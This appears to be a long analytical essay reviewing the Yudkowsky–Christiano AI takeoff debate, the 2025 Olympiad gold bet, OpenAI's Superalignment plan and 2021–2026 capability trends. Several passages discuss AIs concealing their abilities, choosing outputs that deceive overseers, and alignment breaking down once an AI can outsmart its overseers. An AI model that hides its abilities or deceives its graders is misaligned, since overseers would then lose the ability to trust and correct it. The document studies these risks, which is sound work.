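| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025" | AI that can win Olympiad gold | Below |
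| November 2021 | Christiano | "Maybe I'll go 8%" | The same, at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 | Below |

The forecast about clever innovations came closest to the real disagreement. The transformer paper reported gains that Christiano estimated were equivalent to cutting the computing power needed for translation from English by roughly a hundredfold for German and tenfold for French. He counted this as evidence against his own view, but expected such gains to shrink as more people and money entered the field. Yudkowsky expected more of them, and thought AGI would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. He also foresaw that nobody would be able to settle the question, because measuring such a gain requires training the old and new designs to the same level and comparing the computing power used, and he doubted that anyone would publish such data for expensive models.

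### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky posted what he took to be a counterexample. EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games, had reportedly needed only 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. He wrote that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI".

The frame counts differ by a factor of 2,000, but MuZero apparently also played better. Yudkowsky asked how many frames the best earlier method would need to match EfficientZero, and Gwern estimated about four times as many. Christiano replied that methods for this test had improved perhaps fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not surprising. He also doubted that DeepMind had tried hard to learn from so few frames, since MuZero had not held the record on this test even when MuZero was new.

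Two days later, Karnofsky asked why the discussion had not paused once Gwern's estimate came in. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. He had first assumed a tenfold or hundredfold gain, whereas fourfold over two years was normal for software. By the end of the month, DeepMind had published similar results in a paper that barely mentioned learning Atari from few frames. Christiano asked for some credit because several things had turned out as boring as he expected, and Yudkowsky replied, "You win a Bayes point".

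Yudkowsky added that progress looks smooth almost all the time, even in a world where it sometimes jumps. Christiano would therefore win a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more "once every year or two". That is a fair way to score Yudkowsky's view, but it requires him to win sometimes. Those wins would have to be events that he had thought clearly more likely than Christiano had, so both of them had to write down their probabilities first.

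### Translation, companions, cars and chips

They came closest to doing so for commercial products when they discussed machine translation. On 4 November Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median guess was that real-time text translation would be about as good as a somewhat above-average bilingual person typing quickly. He expected it to come from a big language model with some extra training, probably at Google. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 already understood text well enough for very good translation, if somebody could work out how to make use of that understanding. General-purpose language models brought translation of about this quality by 2024, which is consistent with both their views.

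Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about translation revenue. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would roughly double each year, reaching $3.2 billion by 2026 after five doublings. Yudkowsky's model allowed large jumps in the number of users. Nobody can score this disagreement precisely, because people now get translations from chatbots that also write their emails and code under the same subscription. Christiano's figure was also rough. Earlier the same month, he had guessed that revenue from high-quality translation would be in the tens of millions of dollars a year in 2024.

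Yudkowsky's forecast about companion chatbots has a similar problem. He expected them to earn $1 billion a year before AI could drive a car anywhere, but also said he wouldn't be surprised if they had already passed that figure in China, so the forecast may already have come true when he made it. Judging it would also require deciding how much of a general chatbot's revenue comes from people who use it for company.

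Christiano's forecasts about cars were clearer. He gave Tesla a one in three chance of full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave its competitor Waymo a 10% chance of having reached about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024 Tesla still required a driver to supervise its system, and Waymo carried paying passengers in only a few cities. Christiano had given that combination a probability of 2/3 × 9/10, or 60%. Yudkowsky had not given numbers, so this shows only that Christiano's were reasonable. A commenter quoted a very tentative guess by Yudkowsky that everybody would die before self-driving cars arrived commercially. If Waymo's taxis count, that guess was wrong, but the commenter assumed he meant cars that need no human driver anywhere.

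Christiano's general prediction that AI investment would grow a great deal has fared much better than his prediction about Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use for training. He expected the market to boom but competition to reduce Nvidia's dominance and markup. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), the company's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, with $89 billion of it from data centres. These figures don't show Nvidia's markup or whether its rivals grew faster, but they suggest that competitors haven't given it much trouble.

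### How they arrived at the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which pre-university students attempt six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI that wins a gold medal. In November 2021 Christiano wrote that he thought this was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if there were a run of shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and the challenge was met in 2024. Christiano put the chance of the challenge being met that soon at about 1%, which he soon raised to 2%, and the chance of it being met by the end of 2025 at under 4%.

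Somebody then mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that the challenge would be met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". So neither he nor Christiano had a detailed model of theorem-proving. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, and raised his estimate for a gold medal to 8%.

He stayed at 4% for the hardest problem because he thought an AI could win gold by luck without solving it. The first problem of each day is often nearly mechanical, geometry problems can be solved with brute-force algebra, and in some years four solved problems are enough for gold. The AI would also get four attempts, one each year from 2022 to 2025. A commenter who had served on the jury of another mathematics contest thought gold was a much easier target than the hardest problem. He wrote that a program might score 35 points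 on the 2015 paper and still be far from able to solve the hard combinatorics problem.

Christiano published the terms in February 2022. To count, an AI had to exist before the contest and win gold under the contest's time limits. The Grand Challenge also required developers to release the AI as open source beforehand. Yudkowsky had refused to forecast that requirement, which he saw as a silly obstacle unrelated to ability. Christiano invited him to give a probability above 16%, which would earn him more credit if he won. After emailing him, Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as "16% flat".

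It was not entirely clear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Before the contest, Christiano posted his criteria for judging the bet on the page of a play-money prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Only complete solutions would earn points. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal, computer-checkable language, and could generate many candidates if it chose one itself. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano expected companies to grade their own results, and would accept a defensible claim.

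### July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025. Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July with Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a post with the same title that both systems solved problems 1 to 5, failed on problem 6 and scored 35 out of 42. That was the lowest score to earn gold, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

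Willison also quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei on how the company tested its model. The model had two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. It read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof separately and then agreed on the scores. Google said its system also kept to the time limit. IT-Online, a technology news site, reported that the Olympiad's own coordinators graded and certified the Google system's answers by the criteria they use for students.

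Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody had graded OpenAI's answers by the official guidelines, as TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports. This does not affect the bet, because Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading, and Google's certified result would be enough by itself. Partial credit did not matter either, because five complete solutions are worth exactly 35 points. Both companies announced their results within the week in which Christiano had promised to trust developers not to have adjusted their systems. The evidence that they made no such adjustments and did not pick the best of many attempts is largely their own word.

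Christiano won the side forecast about the hardest problem. He had defined it as problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and both systems failed to solve it. The exceptions had mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's earlier systems earned a silver-medal score of 28 by solving four problems, including problem 6, which hardly any students solved. Because problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it.

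Christiano conceded the main question. According to a comment under his 2022 post, the prediction market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", and the market's page lists the resolution date as 9 December. Before the contest, he had written that public progress in mathematics since 2021 was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had competed in the Olympiad himself, and he attributed part of his first, much lower estimate to a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Another commenter, looking back over the exchange, had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

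### What the result was worth

Yudkowsky had given the event 16% and Christiano 8%, so the odds between them move by:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

That is one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky two to one, and someone who had favoured Christiano four to one would still favour him two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

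Even the factor of two is justified only if the bet was a fair sample of how each man thinks. When a reader complained that the factor was far too strong, Christiano largely agreed, since the bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them about a subject neither worked on. He moved the suggestion that people should weight the two men's views this way into a footnote. Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who put it at 30%, on little more than a hunch, beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

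The bet also tested little of what they had argued about. Christiano's claims about smooth progress concerned crowded, profitable fields, and he pointed out in advance that theorem-proving had attracted little investment, had hardly any trend to extend and was of little economic value. Yudkowsky's view did not depend on mathematics staying hard for machines. In September he had told Christiano that machines had perhaps a 65% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended if the end was a long way off, and 40% if it came within about five years.

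Christiano had nevertheless said that a gold medal by 2025 would change two of his broader forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, because powerful AI would look possible sooner. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because the medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does.

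The first change still follows from the result, but the reason for the second is weaker given how the medal was won. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of answering, whereas Christiano had mostly worried that a traditional theorem-prover would get lucky. The models of early 2025 were also already close. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that in a test of models released before the contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given four tries, solved one of the 2025 problems and earned much of the credit on two others. Epoch AI had judged in March that available models had most of what they needed for problems like these. Gold came earlier than Christiano expected, but weaker systems that could do part of the job came first, as he had said they would.

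## How the two sides restated the question, 2022 to 2024

On 2 March 2022, after all the logs had been published, MIRI held a public question session on LessWrong. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah among those answering. According to the announcement on another forum, *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), they were all speaking in a personal capacity.

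Matthew Barnett asked alignment researchers how their work would change if takeoff were half as fast as they expected. Shah answered that halving the peak rate of economic growth would not change his work at all, because "all of the relevant stuff happened well before we get to the peak rate". He cared more about whether a certain kind of alignment method would exist by then. In his usual story, researchers find a way to align AI that needs few resources compared with making it more capable, almost everybody uses it, and regulation deals with those who don't.

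Shah expected Yudkowsky to call this a pivotal act too, performed by "magical low-cost alignment that we definitely do not get before we all die". So he thought their real disagreement was over whether anyone would find such a method in time. AI might help people find one sooner, and several people at the session asked how weak that AI could be. Bensinger said Yudkowsky would want everyone to switch to a weaker, far safer kind of AI if it was enough for a pivotal act.

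### Proposals for weaker AI

Donald Hobson suggested an AI trained only to predict how arrangements of particles behave. Engineers would drag atoms into place on a screen and let the program optimise a motor or a logic gate against a simple equation. The AI would know very little about people, so it would have trouble manipulating them. Vojtech Kovarik replied that blueprints for nanomachines already exist and that the hard part is assembling them. But he also didn't see why people working with narrow AI couldn't manage some pivotal act. He guessed that Yudkowsky had tried many such combinations and given up on them, and suggested that more people repeat the exercise and report what they found. His objection shows that Hobson's tool would leave the hardest step undone, but not that this step needs a dangerous AI.

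Another commenter asked why part of the alignment problem couldn't be put as a theorem, since Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he would pursue a machine-checkable proof if one could save the world. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty is in stating the theorem. He gave the example of an AGI that invents whatever technology it needs to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He wrote that anybody who could state that as a theorem would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

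Soares explained the difficulty with a little notation. Let A stand for actions and O for outcomes. An optimiser is then a function:

f : (A → O) → A

The function f takes a description of which outcome follows from each action, and returns an action. A proof that some f returns the best action is no use, because a program that tries every action already has that property. A theorem could instead require f to find a good action with limited computing power, but it would still assume the description is given. Most of the work is in producing that description, which requires modeling the world at a manageable level of detail, working out what each action leads to, and judging how good the result is. Soares thought that anyone who could do all this could probably build an aligned system directly. He acknowledged that some simpler useful theorem might exist, but he had never heard of a candidate.

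This is a strong objection to relying on proofs. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to judge whether the theorem means what they need it to mean. Most proposals for AI assistance require less than a proof, and for these the participants argued about how good the human checking has to be. Shah said he could no longer think of a good story in which things went wrong when he imagined overseers who knew everything the AI knew. Matthew Gray replied in MIRI's session that overseers find only what they look for. They ask whether the AI's plan will cure cancer, see that it will, and go ahead without asking what else it does. Shah wondered why they wouldn't notice if the AI had arranged the information to convince them. Gray thought overseers could miss problems without any deception, just as programmers fix the bugs that stop a program working but miss those they never thought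 to test for.

Christiano and Shah did not expect good behaviour in weak systems to last by itself. Christiano wrote that when alignment methods fail to scale, they typically work until the AI can outsmart or overpower its overseers, and then break down. Shah basically agreed, and gave a 65% chance that nothing of the intended goals would survive such a failure. Both men were therefore close to Yudkowsky on how a weak system's alignment can fail later, but they were more hopeful about what people could do with the weak system first.

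### The two essays of June 2022

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June 2022, is a long numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe. It sets a low standard for success. Yudkowsky would have accepted an AI that performed a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he did not require provable alignment or exactly human values.

Christiano published "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" two weeks later. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's view on speed. He expected no strong technical obstacle around human level, and thought AI could easily go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He still rejected a sudden jump, but his main objections on intermediate systems were about what people could do with AI in those years.

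Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had ever named a "pivotal weak act", a pivotal act that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous, and he thought this was because none exists. Christiano thought it was a mistake to look for a single act. He argued that aligned AIs could lower the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. He expected AIs to improve AI much as human researchers do, so he saw no reason why they should become superhuman at that work long before they became superhuman at alignment research. If he is right, people need to align only the first AIs that are good at alignment research, which can then help align the next ones.

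Christiano also replied to the idea that an AI might conceal its abilities while it waits. He argued that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out AIs that hold back. AIs doing work that looks slightly less impressive should therefore appear before one that can design nanotechnology. This is a good reason to expect useful research from AI before the most dangerous abilities. It is a weaker reason to expect useful alignment research, because training can select only for work that impresses whoever grades it.

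Yudkowsky focused on the difficulty of grading an AI's output. He argued that people can't tell from reading the output whether its consequences will be good, because it passes through a large and poorly understood world before they appear. He also argued that an AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive people. He did not think people could recognise good alignment research even when other people had done it, and he wrote that giving the field a billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

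Christiano wrote that the claim that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development. In December 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a counterexample to this as a general rule. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. This is because the writer can choose a program that is easy to understand, while the checker has to handle any program.

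Researchers can partly avoid Wentworth's problem by rejecting any proposal they don't understand, as they would a badly written proof. They would lose some good ideas, and an argument that is easy to follow can still have a false premise. Christiano's experience of research also comes mostly from fields where experiments eventually expose mistakes, whereas in alignment people may not survive the decisive experiment. Two people who had thought about the subject for years still disagreed about which alignment research was worth doing, and this is some evidence for Yudkowsky's pessimism about checking such work.

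Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreeing on whether early systems can teach people how to make later ones safe. Yudkowsky wrote that developers have to succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone, and that many of the problems they will face then don't appear in weaker systems. Christiano accepted the first claim, but thought Yudkowsky often slid from it to the much stronger claim that people can't learn from experiments beforehand. He wrote that researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding networks that they couldn't yet meet. He conceded that nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they go ahead, which he thought added far more difficulty for institutions than for science.

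On 15 June, between the two essays, Soares gave a new name, the "sharp left turn", to the phase shift he had described to Ngo. In such a turn, an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields, but its alignment would not. Experiments on weak systems can't refute this, because they would give good results whether or not such a turn was coming.

Early aligned systems might also protect people from later ones directly. At the March session, Steve Byrnes asked what would happen if nearly everyone built well-behaved AIs and one secret military laboratory accidentally built a hostile one. Shah said the answer mattered to his disagreement with Yudkowsky, though less than the difficulty of alignment did. Bensinger thought attackers had the advantage, because physics doesn't allow a shield that withstands the strongest weapons. Another participant in MIRI's session cited a study of programs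 that play the board game Hex, in which a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. That fits a simple model in which a and b are the two sides' computing power:

P(a wins) = a / (a + b)

If the well-behaved AIs had ten times as much computing power, they would win about 91% of contests. But they would win seven in a row only about half the time, so that advantage would be poor protection if one defeat were fatal. Hex may also be a poor model of real conflict, where the stronger side can often stop its rival before a contest starts.

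### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI had meanwhile adopted the plan debated in the essays. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described it in "Our approach to alignment research" in August 2022. OpenAI would first train AIs with human feedback, then train AIs to help people judge other AIs' work, and eventually train AIs to do alignment research themselves. Like Christiano, the three expected checking alignment research to be much easier than producing it. They also thought the AI would only need human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that such a system would be easier to align than one much smarter than people. They listed ways the plan could fail, including Yudkowsky's objection that the least capable AI that could help might already be too dangerous if nobody had properly aligned it.

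On 5 July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would run with vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, and OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. That amount was fixed, so it would fall to 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by the end of the four years.

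The team planned to develop training methods for tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for its causes inside the network. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. This test is a sensible answer to Yudkowsky's doubts about checking, because the developers know in advance which models are misaligned, but it covers only the kinds of misalignment they know how to create.

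In December 2023 the team reported an experiment that trained GPT-4 on answers from a weak supervisor, a model about as capable as GPT-2 whose answers were often wrong. With an added method that gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed on language tasks at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The result suggests that a strong model can learn the intended task from a weak supervisor without copying all of its mistakes. GPT-4 presumably wasn't trying to mislead its supervisor, so the experiment didn't test the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

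MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, gave their fullest reply to the plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They said that fairly weak AIs might help people understand what goes on inside a network, but that seeing a dangerous thought doesn't tell anyone how to build an AI without such thoughts. They also argued against relying on an AI to solve the whole problem, because a human-level one would fail as human researchers had, and people couldn't trust one smart enough to succeed.

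OpenAI planned to run its automated researcher on an enormous scale, so it was counting on the quantity of research as well as the AI's cleverness. But Yudkowsky's remark about a billion dollars also applies to many copies of an AI, because more research helps only if somebody can identify the good work. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

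### The end of the team, May 2024

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI. On 17 May Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities, that safety had come second to "shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. A few days later *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

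This is good evidence about OpenAI. It had made a public, numerical promise, and nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping the promise or force it to. Sutskever's departure also had other causes, since he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in a failed attempt in November 2023.

The closure is much weaker evidence about whether the idea can work. The team never built an automated alignment researcher, so nobody found out whether one would have good ideas or whether people could check them. The team's four-year target would have run to July 2027. But the plan also assumed that a developer with human-level AI would spend a large share of its computing power on alignment while competitors kept advancing, and OpenAI's conduct is evidence against that assumption. A human-level period of several years would not help much if developers used nearly all of it to build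 stronger AI.

Leike kept pursuing the plan. Before the end of May he joined Anthropic to work on much the same problems, including automated alignment research. AI companies and outside researchers began to test this kind of research seriously over the next two years.

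## How fast AI moved through the human range, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment plan needed AI to stay near human level long enough for developers to use it for alignment work. Christiano had forecast in September 2021 that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. A week later he told Yudkowsky that he would measure this by how long AI takes to go from the level of a weak human to that of a strong one. For instance, it might go from the level of the 10,000th-best chess player to that of the tenth-best, or from the work of an engineer who earns $50,000 a year to that of one who earns $500,000.

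Let a(t) be the performance of the best AI at date t on one task, n the performance of a novice, and e that of the best people. The passage through the human range then lasts:

T = t_e − t_n

Here t_n is the first date at which a(t) reaches n, and t_e is the first date at which it reaches e.

Christiano expected AI to take "years rather than decades" to get from strong amateur to best human at the tasks he and Yudkowsky were discussing, such as coding and school mathematics. Programs had taken decades to do this at chess and Go. Yudkowsky expected the time this took to keep getting shorter. Two years would fit both forecasts, but a few weeks, on a task that many well-funded groups were working on, would have counted heavily against Christiano's.

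Every task has its own t_n and t_e, so there is no single date at which AI reached human level, and naming one requires deciding which tasks matter most.

### From chess to school mathematics

Around 2020, AI Impacts collected histories of how long AI took to cross the human range at various tasks. By its count, chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to better than any human, and Go programs took more than 30. Image recognition went much faster. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. One person who had practised on 500 images got 5.1% of a test sample wrong, and another who had practised less got 12% wrong. The best programs went from about 15% errors in 2012 to under 5% in early 2015. AI Impacts counted this as three years, but the range is narrower than the one for chess, because neither person was a beginner in the way a new chess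 player is.

Mathematics is a better test for the years after the debate. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues published human scores for MATH, a set of school competition problems. A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. The best language models then scored about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored about 95% on a sample of 500 of the problems. AI took a little over two years to get from the student's level to the medallist's, and reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad ten months later.

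AI entered this range abruptly. Forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 expected a score of about 13% on MATH by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50%. Yudkowsky would probably have won if he had taken up Cotra's suggestion to bet that MATH scores would break above their trend, although Christiano never wrote down a figure for him to beat.

### METR's time horizons

For software, the best evidence comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, or METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled people to do most of them. They then give the same tasks to an AI and fit a curve to its results:

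P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, β is how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. Five of its results are:

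| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

By May the figure was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because on 3 March 2026 METR corrected its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models.

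METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the strongest models fail too few tasks to show the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's staff already considered the enlarged set nearly saturated in their *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

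A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on the same curve is h·(1/4)^(1/β). In February 2026, before the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The model had an even chance of completing work that would take a person nearly two working days, but it failed one in five tasks that take about an hour. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it will find the human range much longer than the 50% figures suggest.

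METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The January figures give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), an independent statistician, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

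Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which makes the 89-day figure look too fast. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, to Opus 4.5, at 320, the time horizon doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than the original trend.

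AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of past progress, and the same measure can be applied to these figures. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, or 8.1 doublings, in about three years. At the original rate, that would have taken about 4.3 years. The whole advance therefore put AI about 16 months ahead of the old trend, and that gain was spread over many models. AI Impacts counts a single jump of ten years as a substantial discontinuity. Even if Mythos Preview's true horizon were four times as long, that would add only another 13 months.

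On this measure, Christiano was right about continuity. AI took about three years to go from tasks that take people a few minutes to tasks that take them more than a working day. But the people METR timed didn't know the project beforehand, so they were more like new employees than experienced staff. The time horizon also doesn't measure how AI compares with the best engineers, so it covers only part of the passage through the human range that Christiano described.

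### A common scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it less dependent on a single set of tasks. The underlying idea is that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The number α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the fit can be used to compare models that were never given the same test. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. ECI scores can differ by a point or so between editions.

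According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored about 126 and o1 about 142. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Scores therefore rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, then by about 32 points in the next 23 months. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024 and says the best score rose about 90% faster afterwards, at about 15 points a year.

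The index doesn't mark human performance, so it can show how fast AI is moving but not where AI is in the human range. It also shows a change of slope rather than a jump. Christiano expected progress to speed up once AI contributed heavily to AI research, but AI was contributing little in April 2024, so this first change must have had other causes.

Progress may have accelerated a second time. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with research, but cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto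 freno a la IA*, 2026).

These data include models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. With the internal models added, the step becomes part of a steeper line. Christiano expected a similar pattern for coding assistants in 2021. He said their usefulness would rise smoothly, with steps that depended on companies' arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

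### Tests that AI passed within months

Some recent benchmarks have lasted much less than three years. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, started in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the Tier 4 set with a corrected one of 43 problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and it later solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

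Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions and that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, published in March 2026 and revised in April, reports that the best leading model scored 0.5%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the same day it scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory), which used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure, and by that standard the model had not yet matched people.

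Neither test measures progress from novice to expert. No novice could solve a Tier 4 problem, and few mathematicians could solve more than a handful outside their own field, so a score of 5% was already beyond most people. ARC-AGI-3 covers the range from almost nothing to what ordinary people can do.

AI can also move quickly from low to high scores on a test without a jump in capability. Under the index's formula, a score rises from 5% to 95% when C rises by about 5.9/α, where a higher α means a steeper test. At a steady 15 points a year, C rises about 17 points in 14 months, which would be enough to explain FrontierMath if its α were about 0.34. Steady progress would explain ARC-AGI-3's five months only if its α were about 0.9, more than twice the value for FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore the better candidate for a real jump, though developers may also have worked on it specifically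 once it became prominent. Nobody can compare either case with an earlier trend, because the tests were new.

### Strong in some kinds of work and weak in others

Even the leading models differ in what they do best. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's overall index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering. At 15 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress.

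The differences in actual work are larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. So the 50% horizon on this work was below about four hours, months after METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours on its own tasks.

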